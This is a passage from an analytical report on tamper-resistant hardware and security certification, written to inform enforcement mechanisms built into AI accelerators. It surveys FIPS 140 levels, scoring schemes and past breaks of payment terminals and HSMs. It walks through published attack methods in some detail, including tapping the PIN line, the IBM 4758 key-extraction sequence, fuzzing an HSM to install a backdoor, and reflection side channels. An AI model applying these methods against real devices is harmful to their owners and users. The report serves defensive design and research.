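The Envieta QFlex is an HSM on a full-length card that plugs into a server, much as many accelerators do. Envieta (2020) reports Level 3 overall and for physical security in the card's security policy, which covers hardware revisions A and B running firmware version 1.3.0.

The boundary contains four main components:

- a chip that combines a processor with programmable logic and runs the HSM's software
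- a second chip that speeds up encryption and generates random numbers
- a small controller that manages the power-up sequence
- a clock chip with 64 bytes of battery-backed memory (revision B has two of these)

The physical edge of the module is the epoxy that covers these components. The card also has a heat sink and a metal cover.

In revision A, the 64 bytes of memory hold a key from which the HSM derives the protection for everything it stores. Revision B protects that key with two others, one in each clock chip. If a certain pin on the card receives a signal, the module erases one of these two keys, and an administrator can then either restore it or reset the module to its factory state. Envieta doesn't say what produces the signal, but a switch on the server's lid would be an obvious source. The signal comes from outside the cryptographic boundary, so the certificate would provide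 no assurance that such a switch worked.

Several other things the HSM depends on are also outside the boundary, including the host server, which must run Linux with Envieta's drivers and libraries, and the card reader, which administrators use to log in with smart cards. The smart cards can also carry secrets to and from the module, so some of the secrets the epoxy protects may at times be outside it. If an attacker takes over the server and steals a user's password, they can have the HSM sign or decrypt whatever they like while the module works exactly as certified.

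Like IBM, Envieta marks "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. Its module is certified at Level 3, so the certificate doesn't imply that the epoxy can detect drilling.

The certificate also applies only to the versions that the laboratory tested. For the IBM 4770, NIST lists ten hardware part numbers and two sets of firmware, and requires the card to be operating "in FIPS mode". A flexHEG is supposed to accept new rules after installation, so its makers would have to keep the rules separate from the certified firmware or go back to NIST whenever the rules changed.

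The same questions about boundaries apply to the Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI, which NIST lists as a hardware module certified on 28 July 2026. The list doesn't give the level or the boundary. Many of the other hardware modules on it are clearly only one part of a chip, such as Qualcomm's "Crypto Engine Core" or a "Controller Sub Chip Security Subsystem" from Micron. The H100's FIPS certification alone therefore doesn't show that anyone has put one in a tamper-responding enclosure.

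### How many Level 4 modules are there?

Four certificates fit Petrie and Aarne's 2025 count of four Level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines:

- ENFORCER R1, from Private Machines, which sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, a page from a project that archives certification records, dates to May 2021
- the IBM 4769, from November 2021, according to sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*
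- the IBM 4769 with a different set of firmware, in NIST's *Certificate #4553* (2023)
- the IBM 4770 with similar firmware, in the certificate described above

If these are the four that Petrie and Aarne meant, they cover only three hardware designs, because two of the certificates are for the same IBM model.

ENFORCER R1 is the most relevant of these to AI because it isn't a card. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes it as a standalone module with a Level 4 enclosure that erases its secrets after a physical tamper event. HashiCorp's partner page *Private Machines* calls a related product, ENFORCER SRX1, the first "Level 4 certified cloud-ready server". This is a marketing claim, and R1's certificate refers to a list of excluded components, so the claim doesn't establish that everything in the server met the Level 4 requirements.

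All four certificates were issued under FIPS 140-2, and none should still be active. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which agencies could use FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems, after which it would move the remaining certificates to its historical list. Jeremy Allison of the software company CIQ explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that modules on this list keep running, but federal agencies "should not include" them in new purchases. The certificate for an older IBM coprocessor, the 4767, had already moved to the list, and NIST's *Certificate #3164* gives "sunsetting" as the only reason. Historical status therefore does not show that anyone has broken the module.

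Replacements are arriving slowly. Private Machines received a certificate for ENFORCER R2 on 9 November 2026. Two versions of the IBM 4770 were still under review at the end of that month, according to NIST (2026). NIST also shows that the laboratory for the CSe, a module from the German HSM maker Utimaco, was still answering reviewers' questions. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* advertises the CSe for Level 4 but acknowledges that validation is "in progress".

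ENFORCER R2 is probably Level 4, since its predecessor was, but NIST's list of active certificates, which had 754 of all kinds in mid-November, doesn't show levels. At most one of the successors to Petrie and Aarne's four devices therefore had a Level 4 certificate under the current standard, and perhaps none did. This isn't a complete count of the market, since other makers could also hold Level 4 certificates. Anyone who cites "four Level 4 devices" today is citing lapsed certificates, although the enclosures are as strong as before.

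### How long does certification take?

A module appears on one NIST list while a laboratory tests it, and on another after the laboratory submits its report. These lists roughly show how long each stage takes.

The review stage took at least seven months for ENFORCER R1, which sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks from October 2020. Its successor, ENFORCER R2, was already waiting for review on 7 September 2025 and received its certificate 14 months later, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for that module. These figures exclude the laboratory's own work.

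Testing can take longer than the review. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry*, a Google encryption engine entered testing on 30 November 2023 and spent at least 683 days on the list of modules in testing. A Google module with the same name received a certificate on 30 October 2026. If it is the same module, the whole process took 35 months.

At the end of November 2026, 226 modules were in testing and 181 were in review. The oldest entries in testing dated from March 2024. But NIST (2026) describes the testing list as a marketing service for vendors and says it has no detailed information about the modules on it, so some of the oldest entries may be stalled projects. The cases above are also individual examples rather than averages. Still, a maker of a new kind of enclosure should probably expect to wait more than a year, which could be a long time for a chip that its maker will soon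 replace.

### Schemes that score the attacker

FIPS 140 evaluations check a module against a list of features. Two other schemes score, in points, how much effort the best known attack would take.

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products, including smart cards and some HSMs. Its evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They then score each attack on the time, skill, knowledge of the design, access to the product and equipment it requires. Under version 3.1 of the scheme's evaluation manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017), a product qualifies for the highest rating only if every practical attack the evaluators find scores at least 25.

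Suppose one expert takes nearly two months to find a way through an HSM's mesh, using specialised equipment and design documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. The table scores this hypothetical attack twice, once for an attacker who owns the module and once for an attacker who has to work on it inside a bank.

| Factor | Attacker owns the module | Module is in a bank's computer room |
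|---|---|---|
| Time: up to two months | 7 | 7 |
| Skill: one expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge: restricted documents | 3 | 3 |
| Access: unlimited, or difficult | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

The same product, under the same attack, fails the highest rating if the attacker owns it and passes if a bank owns it. A high score for a bank's HSM may therefore depend partly on the bank's locks and guards. If an accelerator's owner wants to break into it, all of the accelerator's points would have to come from the enclosure.

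PCI, the payment card industry's standards body, uses a similar method for payment terminals and has separate rules for HSMs. It divides the points between identification, which is devising an attack, and exploitation, which is carrying it out on a target device. Under version 6 of PCI's terminal requirements, from 2020, getting past the tamper defences to plant a bug that steals PINs must score at least 26 points, with at least 13 for exploitation. Extracting the keys that protect PINs must score at least 35, with at least 15 for exploitation. PCI has its own scoring tables, so its points are not equivalent to Common Criteria points.

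The minimum score for exploitation guards against class breaks, in which an attack found on one device is easy to repeat on every identical device. Someone with 10,000 identical accelerators would need to identify the attack only once but carry it out 10,000 times. FIPS 140 has no equivalent measure. But the score is reliable only if the evaluators find the cheapest attack, and researchers have defeated certified terminals with attacks much cheaper than the rules were meant to allow.

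### Does any scheme claim to resist a state?

None of the three versions of FIPS 140 rates how capable an attacker a module can withstand. NIST designed FIPS 140-1 and FIPS 140-2 against "cost-effective attacks", and its examples of attackers are hackers, organised crime and economic competitors. The stated goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. That works for a bank's PINs, whose value someone can estimate, but it is much less clear what a state would pay to evade treaty limits on its accelerators. FIPS 140-3 adds specific defences but still doesn't rate attacker capability.

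Some vendors claim more for Level 4 than the standards do. Utimaco recommends it for military and intelligence users who face "nation-state adversaries with substantial resources", and claims that its CSe makes the physical security of the site irrelevant. This is Utimaco's own judgement of what Level 4 is good for. FIPS 140-2 does not require laboratories to test modules against such adversaries, though Level 4 may well be the best option commercially available to those users.

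Common Criteria comes closest to covering state attackers, since its highest rating is for resistance to attackers with "high" attack potential. However, a state could mount attacks well beyond the top of its scale. An attack scores 19 points if it takes more than six months and another 8 if it needs experts in several fields. Those 27 points already exceed the 25-point threshold for the highest rating, before counting any equipment or inside knowledge. A product could therefore earn that rating even if its evaluators knew that a team of specialists could break it in a year.

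## How were certified payment terminals defeated?

Payment terminals are the closest precedent for putting tamper response into a mass-produced device and leaving it with people the bank can't trust. They far outnumber HSMs. By 2009, British shops alone took PINs at more than 900,000 tills, according to The Independent. Each terminal has to be cheap enough for a small shop and protect card data and PINs without the bank's supervision.

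Shopkeepers and their staff can handle a terminal whenever they like. Customers sometimes have one long enough to tamper with it, and fraudsters have gained access to others by posing as service engineers. The incentives are also poor, because merchants choose terminals from a bank-approved list but the money at risk is mostly the customer's. When someone used a stolen PIN, European banks often told the customer they must have been careless with it.

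### Two certified terminals

The most detailed public study of these devices is *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008), from the University of Cambridge. It examined the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which the researchers believed were the most widely used terminals in the UK. They bought two of each online for under $20 apiece, then studied the design of one of each and tested attacks on the other.

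Both terminals had real defences:

| | Ingenico i3300 | Dione Xtreme |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Two plastic shells held by four screws | Plastic shells sealed with ultrasound at seven joints |
| Sensors for opening | A lid switch, plus four contacts under the keypad panel | One contact |
| Protection against drilling from behind | A dense mesh filling one layer of the circuit board | None |
| Main processor | Potted and wrapped in a coarse mesh | Potted together with the keypad |

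Ingenico's engineers had anticipated quite subtle attacks. They ran a wall of mesh around the lid switch to stop anyone drilling through to it from a nearby compartment. They also surrounded each keypad contact with a conducting ring connected to the battery, presumably so that injecting a conductive liquid to hold the contact closed would set off the alarm. The Dione was weaker, but potting the keypad and processor together made it harder to record what a customer typed.

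Drimer and colleagues judged that both terminals protected their stored cryptographic keys fairly well. They did not report extracting any keys, but they obtained the customer's PIN and card details from elsewhere.

### The unprotected data line

British chip cards used EMV, a payment system named after Europay, MasterCard and Visa. The customer inserted the card and typed a PIN, which the terminal sent to the card's chip to check. The chip also sent the terminal the account details, including a copy of the data on the card's magnetic stripe. All of this travelled unencrypted along one data line between the card and the terminal's processor.

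Anyone listening to that line could therefore collect everything needed to make a counterfeit card. The chip was hard to copy, but a fake card with only a magnetic stripe worked in cash machines in countries that had not adopted EMV, such as the United States, and in some British machines that still accepted the stripe.

On both terminals, the researchers reached the data line without setting off an alarm. The Ingenico's designers had not meant its rear compartment, which held optional expansion cards, to be tamper-proof. The mesh stopped anyone from drilling through the circuit board there, but the board already had holes, some for sockets that Ingenico had not fitted. A bent paperclip was enough to reach the line. On the Dione, the researchers reached it with a needle from the unprotected rear.

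To pass Visa's evaluation, a terminal had to meet at least one of four conditions:

- defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal
- the terminal would detect someone inserting a bug to steal PINs
- inserting the bug would take more than ten hours
- inserting the bug would cost more than $25,000

Visa had approved both models, but Drimer and colleagues concluded that neither met any of the four conditions, since attaching the tap took minutes with some practice. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson add in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that recording and analysing transactions required some experience in digital design and equipment worth a couple of hundred pounds. A full transaction needs only about a kilobyte of storage, so a small recorder could hold thousands. In the Ingenico, the recorder would fit inside the compartment, out of the customer's sight.

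They repeated the attack on a working terminal in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the shop owner's consent. The attack captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

Mesh designers usually worry about a different kind of failure, such as a hole too small for the mesh to detect or a bypassed track. These attacks involved neither, and the alarms that the researchers tested mostly worked as intended. When they forced the Ingenico open, it sounded three alarms and stopped working. They criticised even this response, because an attacker learns from it that the attempt has failed and can try another terminal. They would have preferred the terminal to report the breach to the bank, which could then decide whether to call the police or display an innocuous fault message.

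### Why the line was outside the protected volume

A terminal needs a slot for the customer's card, so some wiring that carries secrets must reach a place strangers can touch. Drimer and colleagues doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could protect this wiring. They described a thin, flexible circuit that a criminal could leave inside the card slot, between the card and the reader, to transmit the data to a nearby receiver. They had not built the circuit, but it would avoid every tamper sensor, and they found nothing in the terminals that would stop it.

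The designers had also put most of their effort into the keys that protect the bank and the merchant. A readable PIN never leaves an HSM's case, but these terminals sent one to the card every time a customer paid, so a better mesh around the processor would have made no difference.

Encryption would have been a better remedy. EMV allowed the terminal to encrypt the PIN so that only the card could read it, but this needed a more capable chip than the one British banks had chosen. Drimer and colleagues estimate that the cheaper chip saved perhaps $1 a card over 70 million accounts. Even the better cards would not always have helped, because the list of supported PIN-checking methods was unsigned on eight of the 15 cards that the researchers examined. A device that could alter the data as well as read it could therefore make the terminal treat such a card as if it did not support encryption.

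Another remedy was to make the stolen data less useful. In 2002 Visa had recommended that banks put different check values on the chip and the magnetic stripe, so that a stripe copied from chip data would fail the bank's check. APACS, the British banks' payments association, said this was mandatory for cards issued from January 2008. The Cambridge group tested four new cards that February and found a separate chip value on only two, according to its blog, Light Blue Touchpaper (2008).

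Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees already include the first of these remedies, since the guarantee processor is supposed to encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. The attacks on payment terminals suggest that the designers would also have to check what happens when the equipment at the other end can't decrypt it, or falsely reports that it can't.

### How the evaluators missed it

According to an industry insider who had worked on a closely related product, the individual modules met or exceeded best practice. But nobody had told the designers how their module fitted into the security of the whole payment system. Decisions about the mesh, the holes in the circuit board and whether banks would encrypt PINs were split between the engineers and the banks, so each could hope that someone else had dealt with the problem.

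The documentation made the problem worse because it was long and incomplete. The core EMV specifications ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 on testing and 810 from Visa, and many important choices appeared only in banks' confidential documents. Drimer and colleagues wanted a public security document of a few pages that listed each secret, every boundary it crosses and what each component must guarantee. Such a list would immediately draw attention to the data line, which carries the PIN unencrypted from the terminal to the card.

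An evaluator could still have caught the problem, but Drimer and colleagues think the market for evaluations gave evaluators little reason to look hard. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory and will naturally prefer one that is cheap and lenient, so laboratories have an incentive to compete on leniency. Visa or a government body has to approve each laboratory, but the researchers found no case of an agency withdrawing approval, and they suspected that agencies feared undermining confidence in the system. FIPS 140 creates the same incentive, though its government reviewers are a further check.

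Almost everything about these evaluations was secret. APACS had approved the Ingenico model under a standard based on Common Criteria but would not name the laboratory or release its report. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria in the UK, told the researchers that reports on certified products had to be public. But the terminal was only "Common Criteria evaluated", not "certified", so GCHQ had never supervised the work. GCHQ objected only to false claims of certification, and anyone could call a product "evaluated".

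GCHQ had approved the requirements that the evaluators used, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researchers show that Chip & PIN machines are vulnerable to attack* (2008). Those requirements assumed that a terminal could detect a bug on the card interface, which the researchers thought unrealistic. The laboratory may have had to choose between failing every affordable terminal and passing ones that did not meet the requirements.

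Drimer and colleagues proposed paying outsiders to find flaws. The body that licensed the evaluation laboratory would pay $10,000 or $100,000 per vulnerability, depending on the level of the evaluation, so that careless laboratories would cost their regulator money. More than 200 types of terminal had been on sale in Europe, and Drimer and colleagues said theirs was the first open evaluation of any of them.

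### How the industry replied

The researchers sent a draft to the organisations involved in November 2007, three months before the broadcast. None of them agreed that the evaluation had failed.

APACS replied that the devices had passed "at the level of protection identified in the criteria" and would stay in use. It argued that the attack took far more effort than the researchers estimated, would be hard to repeat on enough terminals to be profitable, and was relatively easy to detect through fraud monitoring and inspection. It also argued that criminals had simpler options. APACS said both models had reached the end of their life and were no longer available for new installations, but the researchers found Barclaycard still offering the Ingenico as standard.

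APACS also complained that the paper seemed to describe "a method that doesn't require the tampering to be defeated". APACS meant this as a request for clarification, but the phrase is a fair summary of the attack, which didn't have to defeat the tamper protection because the customer's data was already outside it.

Visa commented on the paper in a letter dated the day of the broadcast, which is on the Cambridge website, although the researchers later wrote that Visa had remained silent. In the letter, Dunn (2008), a senior vice president for fraud management, writes that the paper contained nothing about terminal security that Visa did not already know. He also objected that the paper left the "work factor", meaning the total effort behind the attack, unclear. This objection is reasonable, since finding the weakness took skill and the paper did not say how long the work took. But a criminal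 has to make that effort only once, and each terminal then takes a paperclip and a few minutes. PCI's later point ratings separate these two kinds of effort for this reason.

VeriFone (2008), which by then owned the Dione brand, said the Xtreme had passed the requirements in force at the time and that these had since been revised twice. It would consider supplying newer terminals only if the Cambridge group became an accredited laboratory. Ingenico did not answer the researchers, but said in a statement reported in IT Pro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* that the method needed specialist knowledge and was "not reproducible on a large scale".

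GCHQ defended its scheme, which had not covered these terminals. It said that certification bodies supervise each evaluation to prevent a race to the bottom, and that the fact that no licences had been withdrawn could equally mean that milder controls were working.

The dispute was therefore partly about whether criminals would bother to tamper with terminals at scale. There was already some evidence that they would. Schneier's *Shell Suspends Chip & Pin in the UK* recounts that in 2006 Shell stopped taking chip and PIN at its British petrol stations after criminals planted devices in its terminals. A spokeswoman described the terminals as "fully accredited". More evidence arrived within months of the replies.

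### Terminals altered before they reached the shop

In August 2008 British police seized equipment for tampering with terminals. The Register's *Cybercrime bust highlights PIN terminal insecurity* (2008) reported that banking sources still called such fraud rare, but that people on underground forums were offering the know-how to get past tamper protection for as little as $4,000. That is less than a sixth of the $25,000 that Visa's requirements allowed for an attack on a single terminal, and a buyer could use the know-how on any number of terminals. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) reports that Irish criminals posing as service engineers were caught the same month fitting supermarket terminals with Bluetooth bugs, which let them collect the data by walking past the till. A British court later convicted a man of £2 million of fraud through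 tampered terminals, with the potential for a further £16 million.

The most ambitious case became public that October, when Joel Brenner, the US national counterintelligence executive, told the *Daily Telegraph* that a criminal gang had rigged hundreds of terminals, probably during manufacture in China. According to Finextra's summary of the interview, *Fraudsters rigging Chip and PIN terminals to steal data*, the gang had resealed the terminals perfectly before they went to Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Denmark and Belgium. For nine months the terminals copied card details and PINs and sent them over mobile phone networks to Lahore. American Banker reports an extra chip on the back of the motherboard, and Drimer and colleagues add that the implanted modules could also receive instructions.

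Most public reports of this case repeat Brenner's interview, so the evidence is thinner than their number suggests. Drimer and colleagues describe it as a police discovery, but they too cite the *Telegraph*. The payments consultancy Consult Hyperion was suspicious of the story at the time, and its post *I didn't want to* (2008) called it by far the strangest chip and PIN story of recent days. Finextra reports some evidence beyond Brenner's word. It says a MasterCard investigation was thought to have found several altered terminals in branches of Asda and Sainsbury's, and that retailers had weighed thousands of machines to find others, because a bugged terminal was slightly heavier.

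If the account is right, tamper response could not have helped, because a maker arms it at the end of assembly and it then protects whatever is inside the case, including a bug. Seals would not have helped either, because the gang had closed the cases as neatly as the factory did. Weighing the terminals worked because retailers had many supposedly identical ones to compare, and an inspector with thousands of accelerators of the same model could use similar checks. Brenner thought that previously only a state's intelligence service could have carried out such an operation.

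### Attacks through software

The attacks described so far required someone to alter each terminal individually. Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a Berlin company, found an attack that didn't require this, on the terminal it described as Germany's most widely deployed. Bitdefender's *German Card PINs Exposed Through Vulnerable Magnetic Stripe Terminal* identifies the model as the Hypercom Artema Hybrid.

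SRLabs' *Payment terminals allow for remote PIN capture and card cloning* reports flaws in the software that handled network connections. By sending too much data, an attacker could overflow the memory set aside for it and run their own code on the terminal. Unlike the paperclip attack, this was a class break, because it required no physical access and an attacker could repeat it on every vulnerable terminal they could reach over a network.

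The Artema had an ordinary processor that ran the payment application and a second processor, the security module, that held the keys. SRLabs controlled the ordinary processor and had not investigated whether anyone could extract keys from the module. Stealing PINs didn't require the keys, because a flaw in the module let the ordinary processor control the screen and the PIN pad. A criminal could display the normal PIN prompt and record what the customer entered. They could also change the amount of a payment or send the cash register a false confirmation that a payment had succeeded.

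Banks could fix the software flaws remotely. But SRLabs also found a debugging connection on the ordinary processor that an attacker could use without opening the case. The processor had no setting to disable this connection, so SRLabs expected terminals already in shops to remain vulnerable to anyone with physical access.

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in several other terminals:

- At the Black Hat security conference, a researcher called Nils inserted a malicious payment card that made a terminal collect the details of later customers' cards, according to eWeek's *Black Hat Credit Card Payment Terminals at Risk*.
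- Default passwords on Verifone and Ingenico terminals gave access to service menus, which an attacker could abuse to install malware. EPAM's *‘Millions’ Of Payment Terminals Are Vulnerable To Credit Card Theft Hacks* adds that the terminals encrypted card numbers on the same system that the malware controlled, so the encryption was no help.
- On a recently released terminal, SRLabs gained full control with a publicly known exploit from 2020 and could intercept all the data that the device processed, including card details.

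The SumUp Solo, a small portable payment terminal, has a shield over its most sensitive parts and erases its payment keys if someone lifts that shield. Hackaday's *Aaron Christophel Brings DOOM To Payment Terminal* (2023) reports that Christophel used acupuncture needles to reach two test contacts that were supposed to be under the shield. The contacts gave him full control of the terminal's Linux system, which he used to run the video game *Doom*. Control of Linux does not by itself give an attacker the payment keys, but, as in the Cambridge study fifteen years earlier, a thin piece of metal reached a connection that the tamper sensors should have covered.

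The Artema's division of labour is the most worrying part of these cases for an AI accelerator. A guarantee processor could keep its attestation key safe and still sign false reports if compromised software controlled the readings it received.

### What has PCI changed since?

Grant Thornton's *PTS POI Security Requirement Change Analysis* (2025), written for New Zealand's payments body, compares versions 3 to 6 of PCI's terminal requirements. It finds that the physical requirements stayed largely the same and that most of the changes concern software and the supply chain.

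Version 4 tightened the checks on terminals in transit from the factory and required terminals to verify any application before installing it. Version 5 required makers to provide a way to update the firmware, and added manufacturing and supply-chain security to laboratory testing. Under version 6, approval of a terminal's firmware expires after three years, so the firmware must be reviewed again. These changes address several of the weaknesses described above, including rigged terminals and flaws that appear only after certification. An accelerator with updatable rules would probably need similar requirements, since a single test before sale would provide little assurance about the software it runs three years later.

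PCI published version 7 in May 2025, with 59 changes to the requirements. One departs from the usual rule that a terminal erases its keys when it detects tampering. According to Malone's *Just Published* (2025), the standard now allows keys to survive tampering if extracting a key requires destroying the processor that uses it and the terminal uses forward secrecy, which means that a stolen key cannot decrypt earlier messages. Older designs will remain on the market for some time. PCI allows a 12-month overlap between major versions, so it postponed version 6's retirement for new approvals (PCI SSC, *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements*, 2025).

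It is much harder to say whether fewer criminals now get into terminals. Grant Thornton says that modern terminals are better at resisting physical tampering, citing the fact that newer versions of the standard left the physical requirements largely unchanged. That could mean that the old requirements were working or that criminals had moved to easier targets, but it doesn't measure either.

The organisations most likely to have counts of compromised terminals have not shared them. In 2008 APACS called the number "minimal" but declined to give the number of cases or the losses. VeriFone knew of "a limited number of cases" and had no details. Drimer and colleagues could cite only total UK losses from counterfeit cards, which reached £169.8 million in 2008, up 18% in a year. That total also includes losses from cards that criminals copied in other ways, such as by skimming the stripe and filming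 the PIN with a hidden camera.

Even a reliable fall in tampering could have causes other than better enclosures. Banks have made bugging a terminal less profitable by encrypting PINs and changing the check value on the chip, and criminals can steal card details online without touching a terminal. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* already listed internet, phone and mail-order fraud as one of the two main sources of British losses, along with the use of stolen card details abroad. By contrast, an accelerator's owner who wants to escape a rule on that accelerator can avoid the enclosure only by getting computing power elsewhere.

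## What has defeated hardware security modules and security chips?

The best cryptographic modules in banking and government "withstand all known types of physical attack", according to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*. He thinks attackers can defeat these modules only if the modules run insecure software or rely on insecure devices to interact with users. The published attacks on HSMs fit this description, as do the bugged payment terminals, where PINs leaked from wiring outside the protected processor. However, pirates and researchers have physically broken into many single security chips.

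Anderson's praise applies only to the best modules. He says experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack, and that many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5". Some key thefts took very little skill. Managers who should each have entered one part of a master key often gave all the parts to the maintenance engineer to save trouble. One dishonest engineer got managers to type the parts into a laptop that recorded what they typed.

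### How permitted commands gave away the IBM 4758's keys

The attack on the IBM 4758 is a good test of Anderson's verdict because the module had a Level 4 certificate. Banks used it to run IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), a program that accepts commands from the bank's main computer to create keys, encrypt data or export a key to another bank. In 2001 Mike Bond, a Cambridge researcher, worked out that someone could combine several of these commands to extract keys. He and Richard Clayton then built a working attack. They announced it in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) and explained it more fully in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*.

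The attack targeted the key from which a bank calculates its customers' PINs. The CCA protected it with a Triple DES key made of two 56-bit halves. Triple DES encrypts with the first half, decrypts with the second and encrypts with the first again. The combined key is too long to guess, but if the two halves are identical, two of the three operations cancel out and leave ordinary DES, which is much weaker. The CCA allowed keys with identical halves so that it could work with older systems.

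Even a single DES key would have taken up to 69 years to find with the equipment Clayton and Bond used. Three weaknesses in the CCA made the search much shorter:

- Users could create as many keys as they liked. An attacker who has 16,384 keys and needs to guess only one of them will succeed about 16,384 times sooner.
- Banks enter their most important keys in several parts, which the module combines by flipping bits. An officer who controls one part can therefore change the final key in a known way. Clayton and Bond combined an unknown part with each number from 0 to 16,383, which gave them a family of keys with known differences. Guessing one key in the family revealed the rest.
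- Users could swap halves between keys. By joining halves from two weak keys, an attacker could make a full-strength key and later work out its value.

The attack had four steps:

1. Create a family of data keys and have the module encrypt a block of zeros under each one.
2. Create a family of weak export keys and have the module encrypt one of the data keys under each one.
3. Make a full-strength export key by joining two different halves, and have the module export the PIN key under it.
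4. Away from the bank, search for a data key that matches the results of step 1. Use it to search for an export key that matches the results of step 2, then decrypt the PIN key.

The first three steps took one 10-minute session. Bond's original plan would have needed three sessions, with a week to a month of guessing between them, and the bank might have noticed in the meantime. Clayton and Bond programmed a $995 development board to test 33 million keys a second, about 20 times as fast as a PC. There are 2⁵⁶ possible DES keys, so with 2¹⁴ targets they could expect a match about every 2⁴² guesses, or about every 37 hours. The attack needed two searches, and their searches took between 5 and 37 hours each.

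The attacker did not breach the enclosure and only sent commands that the software allowed, so the mesh and sensors had nothing to detect. This may be the break of an older IBM coprocessor that Petrie and Aarne mention. IBM then changed the CCA to block each technique, so the attack no longer works.

The attack required a corrupt insider, and Clayton and Bond tried it in a simulated bank. But they thought a real bank might well have missed it, because banks kept poor records of the commands sent to their security modules. A module's output is encrypted, so audit designers could easily assume it was harmless.

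Anderson says that most other security modules were worse. Many of the flaws arose because the modules had to work with older equipment. New flaws kept appearing because Visa occasionally required banks to support new cryptographic operations, which could weaken every module at once. Some companies now sell firewalls to protect HSMs from malicious commands. A flexHEG's guarantee processor would face a similar problem, because its rules are supposed to change after installation. Each new rule or command could be safe by itself but dangerous in combination with an old one.

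### A commercial HSM taken over from its host server

In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, who worked for the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, extracted every key from a commercial HSM without knowing any of its passwords. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) doesn't name the model, but Anderson identifies it as Gemalto's SafeNet ProtectServer. The researchers' summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules*, describes the vendor's products as common in major banks and large cloud companies.

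The HSM was a card in an ordinary server, and Bédrune and Campana assumed that the attacker had already taken over that server. Customers could install their own programs on the card, and the researchers inspected their own unit this way. They found that it ran a version of Linux from 2009 and the process handling outside messages had full administrator privileges.

The researchers then looked for bugs by fuzzing, which means sending a program many slightly corrupted messages to see which ones make it fail. They made the messages by randomly changing bytes in example commands from the HSM's documentation. They found about 14 memory errors, one of which let them run their own code on the HSM without logging in. They used it to alter the login check so that they could log in as administrator and install a malicious program with the vendor's own tools.

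The HSM encrypted its most sensitive data under a single key, which it kept in a separate hardware component. Code running on the HSM could fetch that key, so the researchers could copy the whole memory and decrypt it later. They also found a flaw in how the HSM checked signatures on new firmware. This let them install a backdoor that survived updates and made the random number generator predictable, so they could have predicted any keys the HSM created afterwards.

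The vendor fixed all the flaws, but the attack was a class break. An attacker could repeat it on any unpatched HSM of that model after taking over its server. The attack required an HSM to study and a lot of programming skill, but no drilling into the device.

An older HSM, the Luna CA3 from Chrysalis-ITS, had a similar flaw. Bond, Daniel Cvrček and Steven Murdoch reverse engineered the software in its key token and found that someone could introduce a verification key without logging in, then use it to authorise the export of live keys.

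The 4758 avoided this kind of failure because IBM had formally verified its operating system, checking it mathematically against a specification. That didn't protect the banking program that ran on top. The guarantee processor in a flexHEG would need both layers to be sound. It would probably also have to handle far more untrusted data than an HSM, since it reads what passes between the accelerator and the outside world.

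### Signals that cross the boundary

A sealed module still has to draw power, and its circuits produce electromagnetic fields. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to extract keys by power analysis. According to Anderson, every smart card on the market was highly vulnerable, and the industry took a couple of years to develop countermeasures. IBM had put metal shielding and a power filter in the 4758 to block such signals.

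Shielding reduces what a device emits, but an attacker can also send a radio signal in and measure how much reflects back. That amount depends on the circuit's impedance (its opposition to alternating current), which changes slightly as transistors switch on and off. If the probe has impedance Zₚ and the device has impedance Z_d, the reflected fraction is (Z_d − Zₚ)/(Z_d + Zₚ). For example, a 50-ohm probe would receive 9.1% of its signal back from a 60-ohm device, and 9.9% if the device's impedance rose to 61 ohms.

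In *ShieldBypass*, Awal and Rahman (2026) tested whether this works through a shield. They built a simple processor on a programmable chip and ran three programs on it: one that did nothing, one that made a light blink and one that performed heavy arithmetic. They then covered the chip with three shields in turn, one of copper and two that combined metals with magnetic alloys, and placed their probe outside.

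With the shields in place, the researchers could no longer use the chip's own emissions to tell the programs apart. They could still use reflections, because each shield blocks some frequencies better than others and an attacker can choose which frequency to send. They found the same pattern on a microcontroller.

This is much less than reading a key out of an HSM. The three programs were very different, and the researchers averaged 100 readings for every measurement, which is easy when a program repeats and harder when a secret appears only once. They also tested development hardware, which had no certified enclosure. But they needed only ordinary laboratory equipment and a second device of the same type, on which an attacker could find the best frequencies in advance.

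Other researchers have gone further with unshielded devices or different targets. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) mentions earlier work that recovered cryptographic information from reflected signals. It also describes its own method, which injects a signal to make hardware leak low-frequency analog signals that a passive eavesdropper would struggle to pick up.

A mesh wouldn't detect these attacks, because nothing has to touch the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne therefore make protection against non-invasive attacks a separate requirement from the enclosure, on the grounds that such attacks could scale. An attacker might give up on drilling into 10,000 accelerators, but holding an antenna near each one is much less work.

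### How attackers open a single chip

Smart cards and other single security chips have a much worse record against physical attack than HSMs, partly because most have no battery. An HSM's mesh is always active, while a smart card's defences work only when a card reader supplies power, so an attacker can work on the card while it is off.

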